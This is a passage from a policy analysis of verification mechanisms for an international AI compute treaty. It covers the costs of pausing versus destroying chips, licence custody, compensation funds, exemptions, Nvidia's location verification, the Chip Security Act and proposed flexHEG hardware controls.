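Baker and colleagues describe a less threatening arrangement, in which a state licenses its own chips and the other side monitors every licence but can't stop any of the chips. China might accept that sooner than an American veto over its data centres. The arrangement would help to reveal hidden clusters, but a deadlock would again leave the chips running.

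### What a five-day pause costs

Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, from sources published in 2023 and 2024. At that price, pausing 100,000 chips for 120 hours costs $24 million. Rental prices have changed since then, and each $1 increase in the hourly price adds $12 million to the total.

Destroying the same chips would cost about $3 billion, using Baker and colleagues' purchase price of $30,000 each. Scher and colleagues' figure of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025 gives almost the same total. Destruction therefore costs about 125 times as much as the pause, and a pause would have to last 625 days to cost as much. Even if the chips had lost two thirds of their value with age, destroying them would cost about 42 times as much as pausing them.

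The rental price leaves out some of the harm. A company that depends on the cluster could lose customers, and a developer could lose its lead over a competitor. But a paused training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so the owner loses time but not completed work. Destroying the chips does all of this damage and can't be reversed if the alarm turns out to be false.

At these costs, a pause can be worthwhile even on fairly weak evidence. In the earlier fast-harm example, a violation did $100 million of damage a day, or $500 million over five days. If a pause prevents all of that and wrongly pausing an innocent site costs $24 million, a pause is worthwhile once the probability of a violation exceeds 4.6 percent. The probability is 4 percent after a first alarm, just below that threshold, and 41 percent after a second independent check, which makes a strong case for a pause. In the same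 example, pausing after every first alarm would affect about 50 innocent sites a year and could cost up to $1.2 billion, though few of those sites would be as large as this one.

Some designs would destroy hardware without any review. The flexHEG case would wipe the chip's secret keys if it detected tampering, and Petrie and colleagues mention an optional setting that would also blow microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the chip. A clumsy repair could be mistaken for tampering and trigger this response. Wiping the keys seems enough for most purposes, and inspectors could presumably examine the chip afterward and return it to service.

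### Expiry, compensation and exemptions

Like the computing cap in the Estmark case, a pause should expire quickly, say after five days, unless new evidence justifies extending it. But if the chips run on expiring licences, the treaty would allow them to run again on the sixth day, yet they would stay off until someone signed new licences. The state that wanted the pause might refuse to sign.

One solution is to sign the licences in advance and leave them with a neutral custodian, who must release them when the pause lapses. This would suit Petrie's firmware design, where a licence needs only a chip's name and a number. It would be harder with chips that require a signed response to a new random number, since nobody can sign the response before the chip generates the number.

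Compensation would make wrongful pauses easier to accept. With ten wrongful pauses a year on the scale above, a common fund would have to pay out $240 million annually, or about $12 for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The fund would also need a rule for inconclusive cases, since full payment might reward a violator whose violation couldn't be proven, while no payment would punish an innocent operator with poor records.

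Making the accuser pay would not deter a great power, which could easily afford $24 million to delay a competitor's model by five days. The treaty would therefore also need to limit how often one state could trigger a pause, and to give an official the power to reject a request that lacked evidence from a second source.

Some chips will run software that people need, such as a hospital's diagnostic software. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the rules that a flexHEG could guarantee, and Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset to serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. Both ideas would protect users from a regulator that abused its power or failed to act.

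An exemption can also hide a violation. If 5 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster stays on for essential services, those 5,000 chips can perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 56 hours. Checking that each job serves a hospital would take time and expose patients' data. Putting the exempt chips in small groups with slow outside links would be safer, and the chips could still answer queries from doctors. Operators could also arrange in advance for another data centre to take over their most urgent services.

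### What chips can do in late 2026

Location verification is the chip feature closest to general use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server in a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated this on H100s.

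Nvidia built chip location technology into software that customers could choose to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It introduced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company said some overseas cloud providers would have to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the world's stock. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for customers that fail to comply.

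American law may soon require something similar. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The version a House committee approved in March would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. But Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that periodic audits would count as such a mechanism, so the law might not add any new feature to the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that an operator could move smuggled chips before an expected audit.

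The Act would not let anyone turn a chip off. The draft described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* prohibits features that disable a chip without due process, and it leaves the option of slowing chips for a later feasibility study. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, wants to go further and told Reuters in 2025 that he would seek rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he now plans a bill for next year requiring each advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting.

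| Feature | Status in early December 2026 | Published estimate of development time |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrated, and sold by Nvidia | None needed |
| Blocking of unapproved or outdated firmware | Documented by Nvidia for the H100 | None needed |
| Expiring licence in firmware | Proposed | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version, 12 at best for deployment |
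| Expiring licence in hardware | Proposed | 2 to 4 years |
| Thousands of off-switches in each chip | Proposed | None given |
| Networking cap on groups of chips | Proposed | None given, but only minor changes to existing technology |
| FlexHEG fitted to existing chips | Proposed | Less than 2 years to design and test one version |

The firmware and hardware licence estimates come from Petrie's 2024 paper, and the estimates for networking caps and flexHEGs come from Scher and Thiergart. All are judgements by people who study or propose these mechanisms, and no manufacturer has committed to them. The 12 months Petrie estimated ended in 2025, and Foster has not yet introduced his bill. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

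Security is the main reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the protections in leading companies' chips. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a security module made by Intel. To address this, Petrie proposes putting as many as 10,000 independent off-switches in each chip, each controlling a small but essential operation. They would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

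Getting rival states to trust the hardware may be harder than building it. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its location feature could give the United States secret access, which Nvidia denies. A licence that can stop a chip would worry Beijing far more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. That would protect each side from the other's backdoors, but it would also create another way for a fault to shut down a compliant data centre.

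Chips already in use would also lack the new features unless their owners installed an update, which a state with a hidden cluster would have strong reason to avoid. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.
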